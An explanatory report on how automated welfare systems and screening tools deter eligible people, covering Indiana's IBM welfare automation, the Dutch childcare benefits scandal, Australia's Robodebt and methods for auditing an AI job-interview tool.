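IBM's system started in 12 counties in October 2007, then reached 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. Indiana halted the expansion in January 2009, after 59 of its 92 counties had switched. Wu and Meyer used the other counties as a comparison, apart from the two most populous, which were too different from the rest.

Their method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose 10,000 people in the automated counties receive food assistance before the change and 10,200 a year later. Those counties alone would show a 2% rise. Also suppose that the number in the other counties rises from 8,000 to 9,600 over the same year, or 20%, because a recession has begun. If the automated counties had also grown by 20%, they would have had 12,000 recipients. They have 1,800 fewer, so the estimated effect of automation is a 15% fall in recipients.

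Wu and Meyer made this comparison month by month, using records of nearly three million recipients and adjusting for differences in population.

| | SNAP | TANF | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients in automated counties, September 2007 | 251,000 | 36,000 | 352,000 |
| Effect one year after automation | −15% | −24% | −4% |
| Average effect over three years | −10% | −19% | −3% |

Applied to the September 2007 caseload, the one-year falls amount to about 38,000 fewer people on SNAP, 9,000 fewer on TANF and 14,000 fewer on Medicaid. Some people are counted more than once. The percentages are differences in logarithms, which slightly overstate large falls, so the 24% fall is closer to 21% as an ordinary percentage.

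The method assumes that enrolment in both sets of counties would have followed the same trend without automation. SNAP enrolment had moved in parallel for 18 years beforehand, which supports the assumption. Adding neighbouring counties in other states to the comparison gave similar results for SNAP. But the recession began at about the same time as the rollout and may not have hit all counties equally. When the researchers adjusted for local unemployment, the three-year effect on SNAP fell by about a third, to just under 7%. The effect on Medicaid halved and could then have been due to chance.

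IBM had also taken on staff and work in counties that kept the old procedures. The comparison therefore measures the effect of remote processing and would not capture any harm that outsourcing did statewide. The study is forthcoming in *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*.

### Fewer people joining, more people leaving

Enrolment can fall because fewer people join or more people leave. Recipients must recertify, which means proving again that they qualify. In Indiana they typically did this every six months for TANF, every six to 12 months for SNAP and every 12 months for Medicaid. Each renewal exposed them again to the call centre and the document backlog.

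Wu and Meyer measured the share of people outside each programme who joined it each month, and the share of recipients who left. These entry and exit rates can be used to estimate how much each change mattered. Enrolment settles when as many people join as leave, which happens when

share of population enrolled = entry rate / (entry rate + exit rate)

For SNAP, the entry rate fell from 0.85% to about 0.80% a month, and the exit rate rose from 5.9% to about 6.6%. With these rates, the formula gives an enrolled share of 12.6% before and 10.7% after, a fall of 15%.

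| | Change in entry rate | Change in exit rate | Fall in enrolment from entry alone | Fall from exit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP | −6% | +13% | 6% | 10% |
| TANF | −16% | +10% | 16% | 9% |
| Medicaid | −7% | +1% | 6% | 1% |

By this calculation, most of the fall in SNAP enrolment came from people leaving, while most of the fall in TANF and nearly all of the fall in Medicaid came from fewer people joining. The split is rough because the rates are three-year averages and enrolment was not stable during the recession. The increases in exits from TANF and Medicaid could also be due to chance.

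Wu and Meyer put more weight on exits when explaining why TANF lost the most, noting that entry rates fell by a similar number of percentage points in all three programmes. But so few people joined TANF each month that a fall of 0.03 points cut the number joining by about a sixth.

Frequent renewals also mattered. Among 31,500 people receiving all three benefits just before automation, TANF enrolment fell by 10% over the next three years, SNAP by 5% and Medicaid by less than 1%. These were the same people, so differences in who received each benefit cannot explain the gap.

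### Fewer applications or more refusals

The records begin when a person starts receiving a benefit. Someone missing from them may have been put off applying, abandoned the application or been refused, and the study's data don't show which. Suppose that 1,000 people apply in a normal month and 500 succeed, but only 468 succeed after automation. The recipient records would be the same whether 936 people applied and staff approved half of them as before, or all 1,000 applied and staff approved 46.8%.

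Refusals explain part of the fall, since staff rejected people over missing documents and missed calls. The Nation's *Want to Cut Welfare?* reports that denials rose by 54% compared with the previous three years. It gives no source for the figure, and applications also rose in the recession, which would produce more denials even at the same refusal rate.

One result hints that some people did not apply. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is a federal benefit for elderly and disabled people on low incomes. IBM's system did not process it, yet the number of SSI recipients fell by about 3% in the automated counties relative to the others. Wu and Meyer suggest that people may no longer have heard about SSI from a local caseworker. IBM's staff could not have refused these applications, so if automation caused the fall, it probably did so by reducing applications. But the fall could also mean that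 the two groups of counties were diverging for other reasons, which would weaken the whole comparison.

Anyone who did stay away might have expected a long wait on the phone or feared an accusation of fraud.

### Who lost benefits

Economists disagree about whether a difficult application process does any good. It may discourage people with less need for the money, because their time is worth more to them than a small benefit. But it may also exclude the neediest people, if illness, disability or poor education makes the paperwork harder for them. Wu and Meyer found signs of both effects in Indiana.

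They linked the benefit records to tax records from before the rollout and compared people who joined SNAP, people who left and people who remained enrolled. These are the changes in the automated counties relative to the others:

| | People joining | People leaving | Everyone still enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income, 2005–2007 | −8.9% | −7.9% | −2.8% |
| Benefit per person | +8.1% | +3.6% | +1.5% |
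| Share of households with a disabled member | +6.7% | +5.1% | +2.5% |

People who joined after automation were poorer than those who joined before it, which suggests that the missing entrants were relatively well off. People who left were also poorer than those who left before automation, so the extra losses at renewal fell on needier people. An official who saw only the last column, which combines these effects, might conclude that automation had directed help to the people who needed it most.

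An average can hide the harm. Suppose a programme has 1,000 recipients, half in severe need and half in moderate need.

| | Severe need | Moderate need | Share in severe need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled at the start | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Join under the old system | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| Leave under the old system | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| **Enrolled at the end, old system** | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Join under the automated system | 80 | 80 | 50% |
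| Leave under the automated system | 120 | 120 | 50% |
| **Enrolled at the end, automated system** | 460 | 460 | 50% |

Automation keeps out 40 people in moderate need and removes an extra 40 in severe need. The mix of recipients stays the same, so an evaluation based on average need would show no change.

Wu and Meyer attribute the pattern to differences between the people who apply and those who renew. People with higher incomes tend to use benefits briefly, so they are more common among new applicants than among those renewing. People in greater need stay longer and face more renewals. New applicants are "less needy" only in comparison with people renewing. Those who joined SNAP just before automation had an average income in 2007 of about $25,200, adjusted to a family of four.

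People who lost benefits and then returned make the result for new entrants harder to interpret. If a very poor family loses SNAP in March and gets it back in June, it counts once among the people leaving and once among the people joining. Both groups then look poorer, even if no better-off applicant stayed away. This probably happened to some extent. Entries to SNAP fell only in the first six months and then rose slightly above their normal level, which Wu and Meyer attribute to people returning. The finding about people who left is therefore better supported than the finding about people who never joined. The patterns for TANF and Medicaid were similar but less clear.

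In *Program Recertification Costs*, Homonoff and Somerville (2021) also found that renewal can remove people who need help. They compared SNAP recipients with earlier and later dates for their renewal interviews. A later date left less time to reschedule a missed interview and reduced successful renewals by 22%. The people who lost benefits because of the later date were as needy as the average participant. Most returned quickly, but a quarter were still without SNAP more than a year later.

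Wu's earlier poster on Indiana, *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being*, used census surveys and reported that the households screened out were more likely to include disabled people and had less education. By contrast, the later study, which followed individual recipients over time, found that the people missing were, overall, slightly less needy than those who remained. Looking separately at people entering and leaving the programme shows how both findings could arise.

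### What lasted after the system ended

Indiana cancelled its contract with IBM in late 2009. The system that replaced it moved decisions back to local offices and gave people more chances to meet staff in person. In 2016 the Indiana Supreme Court ruled that IBM had materially breached the contract. The court later upheld $125 million in direct damages, which compensated the state but not the people who had lost benefits (Indiana Supreme Court, 2019).

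Four years after the system ended, Medicaid enrolment in the formerly automated counties was still 2% below the level implied by the comparison. SNAP enrolment was 3% lower, though that gap could be due to chance. TANF enrolment had fully recovered, probably because its time limits meant most people on it in 2007 would have left by then anyway.

Medicaid enrollment may have recovered slowly because some people who lost coverage, or failed to get it, never applied again. The system would then have kept deterring them after it was gone. The researchers did not test this explanation. The lasting effect on Medicaid is also uncertain, because IBM's system reached whole groups of counties at once, and when the researchers account for this, they cannot rule out chance.

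### What a review of decided cases would have found

Auditors check a random sample of active SNAP cases for payment errors, so families that have wrongly lost their benefits are not in the sample. After 2008, the share of Indiana cases receiving too much money fell sharply compared with the rest of the country, which made the new system look successful by those checks alone. Wu and Meyer acknowledge that some of the people it screened out were probably ineligible.

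A review that included refusals and closed cases could have found more of the harm, depending on what the reviewers checked. The nun did miss her interview, so a reviewer who checked only whether staff had followed the rules might have approved the closure, while one who checked whether she still qualified for benefits could have found the mistake. Neither check would have found people who gave up before applying.

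Comparing racial groups would have helped little, because the new system made renewal harder for both white and non-white recipients. Automation raised the non-white share of people leaving SNAP only from 17.3% to about 17.9%. On those figures, both groups still kept their benefits from one month to the next at almost the same rate, so the impact ratio would have been about 1.0.

Official performance figures were misleading too. In May 2008, the head of the state's welfare agency told legislators that Indiana was "serving more people statewide and in a timelier manner" than ever before. But the recession was making more people eligible, so a growing caseload did not prove that the system worked. Call-centre workers who had fallen behind also sometimes recommended refusals early to make their work look timely. People refused this way could appeal or apply again, but either could take months.

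Comparing counties would have revealed the problem much sooner, and a staggered rollout allows this comparison while a system is still expanding. There were also warning signs outside the welfare offices. The Nation reports that by February 2008, the number of households receiving food stamps had fallen by more than 7% in Delaware County, one of the first to switch, while requests for food assistance had risen by 4% across the state. Calls to a local helpline about food pantries doubled. The callers could have included people who had been refused, had lost their benefits or had never applied.

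## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and fear of claiming

Some people do not claim a benefit because they fear having to pay it back. Many Dutch officials believe this fear spread after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. The harm to those parents is well documented, but it is much harder to tell whether the scandal made other eligible people stop claiming.

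### How parents became suspects

The Dutch childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for registered childcare. Between 2012 and 2018, the tax authority stopped the benefit for thousands of parents it wrongly suspected of fraud and ordered them to repay money they had already spent, often tens of thousands of euros. *Niet-gebruik inkomensondersteunende regelingen SZW* (Slagman, Lauritsen and colleagues, 2023), a review of 114 studies for the social affairs ministry, cites a 2020 parliamentary inquiry into what went wrong. Officials had been quick to see fraud in small administrative mistakes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

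A machine-learning model scored applications for risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model considered whether applicants had Dutch nationality, and ruled this unlawful and discriminatory. But the model did not order repayments, and it accounts for only some of the cases. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency. The scandal is therefore evidence about harsh enforcement, in which an AI model played a part.

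An auditor could have looked at the model's inputs and discovered that it used nationality. Comparing the applicants it flagged might also have revealed unequal treatment. Neither check would have identified parents who heard about the repayments and decided not to apply.

The number of victims is now in dispute. The government expected to compensate several thousand people and ended up compensating 44,000, who received at least €30,000 each. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources say at least 20,000 of those compensated were not victims. The government had assumed these parents lost their benefit without a warning letter, but records show that many did get one. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the findings, and said it could not tell how many parents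 it had wrongly compensated without reassessing every file.

This matters for studies of how the victims behaved afterwards. Suppose the scandal made real victims 20 percentage points less likely to claim other benefits and had no effect on the others. If 20,000 of the 44,000 were not victims, a study of all 44,000 would find a fall of only about 11 points.

### Why claiming can feel risky

Even without a false accusation, Dutch claimants often have to repay money. The state pays four means-tested benefits in advance, for childcare, rent, health insurance and the general costs of raising children (here called the child supplement). Applicants estimate their income for the coming year, and the authority corrects the amount once it knows what they earned. According to *Evaluatie toeslagenstelsel*, an evaluation for the finance ministry (Kok, Heil and colleagues, 2022), 6.3 million households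 received at least one of these benefits in 2020. Of these, 1.4 million had to repay something and 2.1 million were owed more. Most repayments caused no trouble, but about 130,000 households struggled with them.

Fear of repayment adds to the burden of applying and can outweigh a small benefit. Suppose a woman is entitled to €20 a month, or €240 a year. She thinks there is a 2% chance that claiming will lead to a debt crisis, which she would pay €15,000 to avoid. Her expected loss of €300 exceeds the benefit, so she does not claim. If she were entitled to €200 a month, she would claim despite the same fear.

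Fear should therefore deter people mainly from small benefits, and small benefits do go unclaimed more often. *Monitor niet-gebruik toeslagen* (Vroonhof, Fris and colleagues, 2025), a study for the benefits agency, estimates that 29% of people entitled to less than €400 a year for health insurance did not claim it in 2021, compared with 7% of those entitled to at least €1,200. But people who are not afraid may also decide that €20 a month isn't worth the paperwork, so this pattern does not show how much fear matters.

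Some people reduce the risk by waiting until they know their income for the year and then claiming for the whole year at once. Slagman and colleagues warn that people who put off a claim may never make it, and that those on low incomes often can't wait for the money. People who do claim late can go a year without help, yet the official records will show them as claimants.

### What surveys and an experiment found

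The National Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the Dutch government, blames a crisis of trust for people's avoidance of public support. In written answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2025), the government also accepted that some people forgo benefits because they distrust the state or worry about repayments. Neither estimated how many people do so. The fear was present in 2017, a year before the scandal became widely known. Slagman and colleagues cite research from that year by the city of Amsterdam into an income supplement for older people, in which most respondents distrusted the government because they were afraid of having to repay money.

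Olaf Simonse and colleagues interviewed low-income households and found that fear of having to repay benefits was the main reason they avoided them. But in a later survey of 905 people, the researchers found that this fear explained only a small part of why eligible people did not claim health and child benefits.

Both findings could be right, because many people who don't claim have never decided whether to. Suppose 70 of 100 non-claimants wrongly think they don't qualify. The other 30 know they qualify, and 20 of them don't claim because they are afraid of having to repay. Fear is then the main reason among people who chose not to claim, but removing it would lead at most 20 of the 100 to claim.

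A 2023 online experiment in the city of Groningen tested how mentioning repayment affects people's willingness to apply for a benefit. About 3,500 residents who had received an energy allowance for low-income households each read about an imaginary benefit from the city and rated how likely they were to apply. For a randomly chosen group, the description warned that people would have to repay money they were not entitled to and could be fined for deliberately giving false information.

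The warning made people only slightly less likely to say they would apply. Having to send in bank statements and being allowed to spend the money only on bills the city had approved also put them off. People with low trust in the government (a score of about 4 out of 10) rated their chance of not applying about 9% higher than people with high trust (nearly 8 out of 10). The experiment did not vary trust at random, so something else about distrustful people could explain that difference.

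People may still fear repayments even though the warning had a small effect. Dutch governments have punished benefit fraud severely for two decades, so people who read no warning may have assumed the same rules applied. Telling job seekers about AI may have little effect for the same reason. The experiment also measured intentions, and the most distrustful residents may have ignored an invitation from the city.

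Kok and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 people who were receiving benefits. Only 9% described their experience as negative, and fear of having to repay was especially common in that group. Since all the respondents had claimed benefits, the survey can't measure how many people were too afraid to claim.

### How to count people who do not claim

The CPB, the government's economic forecaster, assumes in its purchasing-power forecasts that everyone entitled to a benefit receives it, as a minister told the Tweede Kamer in the 2019–2020 session. A household too afraid to claim therefore looks better off in the forecast than it is.

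To find the missing claimants, researchers use registers, which are official records covering the whole population. Verberk, Hofland and colleagues (2025), in *Onbenut recht*, a CPB study of the rent, health and child benefits, linked anonymised records of income, wealth and households. They calculated what each household was due on 1 January and on 31 December. If a household qualified on either date for at least €24 a year, the smallest amount the state pays out, they checked whether it had received any money for that year. The non-take-up rate is

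*N* / (*N* + *C*)

where *N* is the number who appear entitled but received nothing, and *C* is the number who received the benefit. The researchers treat everyone who was paid as entitled, even if the records suggest otherwise.

Wrongly counting households as entitled therefore distorts the estimate much more than wrongly excluding them. Suppose 1,000 households are entitled, of which 900 claim and 100 do not, so the true rate of non-claiming is 10%. If the records wrongly show 50 ineligible households as entitled, all 50 count as non-claimants because none of them will have been paid. The estimate rises to 150 out of 1,050, or 14.3%. If the records instead wrongly show 50 entitled households as ineligible, and 45 of these claim, the researchers add those 45 back because they were paid. Only the five non-claimants are left out, and the estimate falls to 95 out of 995, or 9.5%.

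Vroonhof and colleagues, who used a similar method, list many ways such errors arise. The registers don't include income taxed abroad, so someone with a good foreign salary can look poor enough to qualify. They also don't show whether an unmarried couple has signed a cohabitation contract, which can determine whether both incomes count.

The estimate may miss some of the scandal's victims. Their compensation does not count towards the wealth limits for benefits, but the researchers could not identify it in the data. A mother with €30,000 of compensation in her savings account may therefore look too wealthy for the rent benefit. The researchers add her back if she claims it, but if she is too frightened to claim, the estimate leaves her out. The study for 2021 used wealth on 1 January of that year, soon after the government decided to pay compensation, so this error could grow in later years.

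The registers also do not distinguish people who never applied from people who applied and got nothing. Verberk and colleagues used final payments, after any repayments, so a family that claimed, received the money and then wrongly had to return all of it would look like a family that had never claimed.

Verberk and colleagues estimate that 12.0% of entitled households did not claim the rent benefit in 2021, while Vroonhof and colleagues put it at 11.0%. Their estimates of the money these households missed differ far more, at €246 million and €474 million. If the scandal raised non-take-up by one percentage point, the effect would be no larger than the gap between the two teams' rates. Even so, one point for the health benefit represents about 55,000 people who go without money they are owed.

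### Claims before and after the scandal became known

Kok and colleagues concluded that the scandal does not seem to have increased non-take-up. Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, reports this conclusion, and Slagman and colleagues repeat it, but all three rely on the same evaluation, which covered the years up to 2020. The committee that supervised the evaluation warned that the researchers could measure whether the system was reaching its goals, but not the effects of policies.

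The CPB study has more detailed figures and continues to 2021. If the scandal made people more afraid to claim, the effect should be strongest among people whose income is hard to predict, since they are more likely to have to repay. It should also be strong among people who have just become eligible and must decide whether to claim for the first time.

| Share of entitled households that did not claim | 2018 | 2021 |
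|---|---|---|
| **Rent benefit, all households** | 10.1% | 12.0% |
| Living mainly on self-employed income | 24.5% | 25.6% |
| Newly retired | 19.1% | 18.8% |
| **Child supplement, all households** | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| Living mainly on self-employed income | 14.7% | 12.7% |
| First child born that year | 12.7% | 15.7% |

A change in the rules, rather than deterrence, explains most or all of the overall rise in the share of eligible households not claiming the rent benefit. In 2020 the government abolished the benefit's income limits, so households with higher incomes became eligible for small amounts, and many of them did not claim. According to the ministry's letter, an estimated 7% of households below the old limits did not claim in 2020, a lower share than in 2017.

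For the child supplement, the fall might hide a deterrent effect. Since 2019 the authority has paid it automatically to families that already receive certain other benefits. These families don't have to apply, so fear of applying can't stop them from getting it.

Self-employed people often leave benefits unclaimed, which fits the idea that unpredictable incomes make claiming risky. *Benutten van Toeslagen* (Berkhout, Bosch and Koot, 2019) found that uncertainty about income was an important reason for non-take-up between 2011 and 2016. But non-take-up of the rent benefit rose less among self-employed people than among households in general, and it barely changed among newly retired people.

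Among new parents, non-take-up of the child supplement rose by 3 points while the overall rate fell. This could be a sign of fear, particularly since the scandal was about parents. But the typical new parent who didn't claim was missing only about €22 a month, and the number of such households doubled from roughly 2,000 to 4,000. In 2020 the government made the supplement more generous to couples. If this made more couples eligible for small amounts, it could have raised the rate just as the rent reform did.

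Verberk and colleagues estimate that non-take-up of the health benefit rose from almost 11% in 2018 to just over 12% in 2021, an increase of 109,000 people. Kok and colleagues, using the tax authority's estimates, found that it was stable from 2015 to 2020. The CPB study did not examine why people do not claim, so fear is only one of many things that could have contributed to the rise.

### The childcare benefit itself

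The CPB study left out the childcare benefit, where the scandal might be expected to have had the greatest effect. Kok and colleagues estimated that 4% to 5% of entitled households did not claim it in 2018, and Vroonhof and colleagues put the figure at 3.4% for 2021. The difference may not reflect a real fall, because the methods differed and the second estimate rests on just 70 non-claimants in a labour force survey. Chance alone gives that estimate a margin of error of at least 0.8 percentage points.

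A larger problem is that parents are entitled to this benefit only if they use registered childcare. Suppose 1,000 families use such childcare and 34 do not claim. Another 100 then become too frightened to claim. If they keep paying for childcare without the benefit, the non-take-up rate rises from 3.4% to 13.4%. But many families can't afford that. If all 100 turn to grandparents or work fewer hours, they no longer count as entitled, and the rate rises only to 3.8% (34 out of 900), so the estimate leaves out almost all of the effect.

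Researchers could avoid this by studying all working parents with young children, whether or not they use registered childcare. A fall in the number using it after the scandal would be a warning sign, although the pandemic also changed how parents worked and looked after their children.

### What would settle the question

These studies neither prove nor rule out that the scandal made other eligible people stop claiming. They make a large, general effect on the rent benefit unlikely, but a smaller effect, or one concentrated among people who knew a victim, could easily go unnoticed in the national averages.

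The scandal is harder to study than Indiana's automated welfare offices because the news reached the whole country at once, leaving no unaffected areas for comparison. But some people were much closer to the scandal than others. Researchers could link the victims' files to population registers to identify their siblings, neighbours and other customers of their childcare agencies. They could then follow those who became entitled to a benefit for the first time, for example by retiring.

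As in the Indiana study, researchers could compare the change in non-take-up among victims' relatives with the change among similar people with no link to a victim. They would need several years of data from before 2018 to check that the groups were comparable, and data from well after January 2021, when the government resigned. Reliable figures take two to three years to become available, and both register studies stop at 2021.

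A benefit that the authority pays automatically could serve as another check. If the scandal deterred people from applying, the gap between relatives and other people should appear only for benefits that require an application. If it also appeared for automatic payments, some other difference between the two groups would probably explain it.

### Robodebt in Australia

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government also demanded money that many people did not owe, but it used simple arithmetic instead of machine learning. From 2015 to 2019, it compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their annual income in tax records, which it often spread evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed unemployment benefit for the other half. Averaging made it look as though she had earned A$1,000 every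 fortnight, including those when she reported no earnings, so the system calculated a debt.

In 2021 a federal judge found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. These figures do not show how many of those people later went without a benefit for fear of another debt, or how many others the news deterred.

Robodebt could offer a better test of that fear than the Dutch scandal, because the government knows who received a debt notice and when. Researchers could take people with similar jobs and earnings who became unemployed in the same month, and compare those who had already received a notice with those who received one later. If the first group was slower or less likely to claim, fear of another debt would be a plausible reason. The comparison would work best for people who lost their jobs before 2020, because that year the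 government announced refunds and temporarily almost doubled unemployment benefits. It would still miss people who never received a notice but read about the scheme and decided not to claim.

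## How to measure people who never applied

Six methods can help estimate how many people a screening tool deters from applying. The table starts with records an organisation may already hold and ends with changes to how it introduces the tool.

| Method | Data it needs | What it assumes | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging each stage | Number of people at every step from first page view to submission | People leave at the step that puts them off | The organisation or its software vendor |
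| Outside benchmark | Applicants by group, and an estimate of the eligible pool | Without deterrence, applicants would resemble the benchmark population | Anyone with the applicant numbers |
| Survey | Answers from people who qualified but did not apply | People know their reasons and give them honestly | The organisation for its own visitors, a statistical agency for everyone |
| Testers | A record of what an applicant meets at each step | Real applicants meet the same process | Anyone |
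| Randomised notice or format | Application rates for people assigned by chance | Each person sees only one version | The organisation, or researchers working with it |
| Staged introduction | Application rates at each site, before and after | All sites would otherwise have changed in the same way | An organisation with many sites |

A hypothetical parcel company can show how they differ. It asks applicants for customer-service jobs to record answers, which an AI model scores. Each year 12,000 people, half of them women, open its job page and confirm on the first screen that they meet the minimum requirements.

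### Logging each stage

Suppose that of every 1,000 eligible visitors, 600 start the form, 430 reach the recorded interview and 280 submit an application. Outcome data cover only the 280 who applied. A log of visits also records the 400 who left after reading the advertisement, the 170 who left during the form and the 150 who left at the interview.

The company can't attribute all 150 losses to the interview, because some people would have given up at any final step. The interview may also have caused some of the other losses, since the advertisement may mention it. Someone who hears about the interview from a friend may never open the page.

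Even detailed logs have gaps. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used click data from Freelancer.com, a website where freelancers bid for short jobs. They measured the time between an applicant's first click on a job and when they applied, but got a usable figure for only 70% of applications. For 18% there was no click, and for 6% the first click came after the application. These workers had probably used software that reads job posts without opening the page. An employer with the same problem would count such people as applicants but not as visitors, so its completion rate would look too high.

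Logs often lack demographic data, too. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, reports in *Fairness, bias and discrimination* that most recruitment tools it looked at put an optional demographic question at the end of the process. An employer therefore doesn't know the sex or race of people who left earlier. Guessing from names is a poor substitute. Simmons & Simmons' *AI in recruitment* reports that the ICO considers inferred gender and ethnicity too inaccurate for monitoring bias, and therefore in breach of data protection law.

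The parcel company could move the question to the first screen, though some visitors may fear that their answers will count against them. It could test whether asking early makes people leave by showing the question early to a random half of visitors and comparing how many in each half continue.

Tracking also raises a privacy problem, because people who only looked at a job page may not expect the company to keep a record of them. To count how many people leave before applying, the company needs only a random code for each visit, the last step reached and the optional answer about group. It can delete the codes once the vacancy closes. But with so little information, it cannot send a survey to people who left or recognise someone who returns on another device.

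### Comparing applicants with an outside estimate

Over a year, 3,360 people apply to the parcel company, and 1,560 of them (46%) are women. Whether that is fewer women than expected depends on what the figure is compared with.

| Benchmark | Women's share | Women expected among 3,360 applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers within commuting distance | 48% | 1,613 | 53 |
| People already doing customer-service work there | 64% | 2,150 | 590 |
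| Applicants for similar jobs at other local firms | 45% | 1,512 | None (48 more than expected) |

An auditor could defend any of these three benchmarks. The figure for all workers includes many people who would never want the job. The figure for people already in customer service reflects past hiring, including any discrimination. Rival firms' applicants are a poor guide if every firm deters the same people, a weakness that also affected the regulator's case against Townstone. An auditor who picks the benchmark after seeing the results can pick the one that supports a preferred conclusion, so the auditor should choose beforehand or publish the results for all three.

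Like the impact ratio, this method misses deterrence that affects women and men equally.

One source of US benchmarks may soon disappear. Since 1966 the EEOC has required companies with at least 100 employees to report the number of workers by sex and race in each of ten broad job categories. In July 2026 it voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement, arguing that the burden outweighs the benefit, as Greene (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. These reports cover people who have jobs, so they were never a precise measure of who might apply. Census and labour force surveys would remain, but they provide little information about a particular employer's staff.

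### Asking people who did not apply

The New York Fed's question about credit can be adapted for jobs: "In the past three months, did you see a job that you wanted and were qualified for, but not apply? If so, why?" People should answer in their own words before they see a list of reasons. Otherwise, someone who gave up because the form was long might tick "AI interview" just because it is on the list.

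The parcel company could ask people leaving its website a question like this. Suppose 1,000 leave, 200 answer and 60 of those blame the recorded interview. That is 30% of the people who answered, but the true figure for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 800 had the same reason, to 86%, if all of them did. The company could narrow that range by paying a random sample of the 800 to answer. People who distrust the company are probably the least likely to reply without payment.

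Focus groups can help researchers decide what to ask in a survey. For *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025), Revealing Reality held online focus groups with 33 job seekers on behalf of the ICO. According to the ICO's later summary in *Recruitment rewired*, participants generally accepted software that filters CVs but were warier of behavioural assessments. A survey should therefore ask about the two separately. The sample is too small to estimate how common a view is, and the study was not about people who had given up looking for work.

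Surveys can also collect the facts needed to estimate whether non-applicants would have been accepted, as Ladeira did for credit cards. But what people say they will do is a weak guide to what they do, so it is better to ask about a particular job they recently decided not to apply for.

### Sending testers through the process

Outsiders can learn what applying involves by doing it. In *Essential Work*, a study for the research group Upturn, Rieke, Janardan and colleagues applied for entry-level jobs at 15 employers that each had more than 200,000 US staff. They sent one application to each employer between January 2020 and March 2021, using a researcher's real name and a generic CV. They took screenshots of every step and recorded the web traffic, which sometimes revealed which vendor's software the employer used.

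Much of what they found was ordinary online forms and tests, not AI. Eleven employers required consent to a drug test, and six to a background check. Two asked for a full Social Security number before offering an interview. Nearly all asked when the applicant could work, but only two said which shifts were available. Three asked what pay the applicant wanted without saying what the job paid.

Five employers gave tests. Home Depot asked applicants whether dropping litter in a park would trouble them less if the park was already dirty. Only Walmart reported a test result, and it told the researcher that they had failed without saying which test. Help for disabled applicants could be hard to find. CVS told people to contact its accommodations team but gave no contact details.

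These steps make applying harder, and someone with a criminal record might well stop at the request for a background check. Rieke and colleagues say that such requests can put people off, but their study could not measure how often this happens, because a researcher whose job is to finish the form will not give up as an applicant might. One application per employer also cannot show whether other people get different questions.

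The researchers also could not see what happened to their answers. They knew the software could rank applicants automatically, but not whether a given employer used that feature. They concluded that nobody can fully assess these systems from outside.

A larger study could send testers in different circumstances, such as one who uses a screen reader and one who has only a phone. If the same application takes one tester 25 minutes and another 70, the employer's process puts a greater burden on the second. Researchers could then ask the employer for its logs for the steps where the testers' times differ.

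### Randomising the notice or the format

None of the methods so far can show that a person would have applied under a different process. An employer can test this by randomly showing each visitor one of two versions of the process, as researchers did in the hiring experiments.

Employers cannot always test the effect of a notice about AI screening by withholding it from half the candidates, because they may have a legal duty to tell candidates about automated decisions. They can still vary how they explain the tool, or vary the format and describe each version truthfully. Many employers don't realise that the duty applies. The ICO's *Key findings* reports that many did not think they were making automated decisions, so their privacy information did not fully explain them.

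The two versions must also treat people fairly. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* tells employers that include human review to apply it consistently to all candidates within a hiring stage. *Algorithms in the hiring room*, a guide from the law firm Browne Jacobson, gives the same advice. A trial in which people review half of the candidates and software alone decides on the rest would conflict with this. The parcel company could instead compare recorded answers with typed ones and have the same recruiters decide on both.

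Some people will see both versions, for example by opening the page on a phone and later on a laptop. If a tenth of those assigned to the recorded interview apply through the typed form instead, a true fall of 5 percentage points in applications will be measured as 4.5 points.

### Introducing the tool in stages

The parcel company could introduce the recorded interview at ten of its 20 depots, chosen at random, and use difference-in-differences, the method economists applied to Indiana's counties. Unlike a trial on the website, this can detect people who hear about the interview and never open the page.

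Choosing the depots at random matters because managers would otherwise probably start with those that receive the most applications. Applications at an unusually busy depot are likely to fall anyway, and that fall would look like an effect of the tool.

Applicants can also move between depots. Suppose the interview drives 100 people away from one depot, and 60 of them apply to a nearby depot that still uses the old process. Applications fall by 100 at the first and rise by 60 at the second. Comparing the two depots would therefore show a difference of 160, although the company has lost only 40 applicants. Putting neighbouring depots in the same group would reduce this error. But with only 20 depots, a new employer opening near two of them could still distort the result, however many people apply at each one.

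### A worked audit

The parcel company decides to test its recorded interview on visitors to its job page. The eligible pool for this audit is everyone who opens the page and confirms on the first screen that they can legally work and cover the shifts. The same screen includes an optional question about sex, which everyone in this example answers.

A random half of these visitors see the usual route, with a recorded interview that AI scores. The other half see an alternative in which applicants type their answers to the same questions. Everyone who completes either route takes a supervised work test, and the company offers a job to everyone who passes. During the trial, the AI scores don't exclude anyone. If they did, the company couldn't tell whether it was losing good people because they stayed away or because the AI rejected them.

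The company first works out how many visitors it needs. If it expects *p*₁ of visitors to apply on one route and *p*₂ on the other, the number needed on each route is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of the chosen size if it exists. The company needs about 1,330 people on each route to detect a fall from 33% to 28%, and about 5,400 on each to detect a fall half as large.

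It also wants separate answers for women and men, so it needs 1,330 women and 1,330 men on each route, or 5,320 people in all. It runs the trial for six months and gets 6,000 people.

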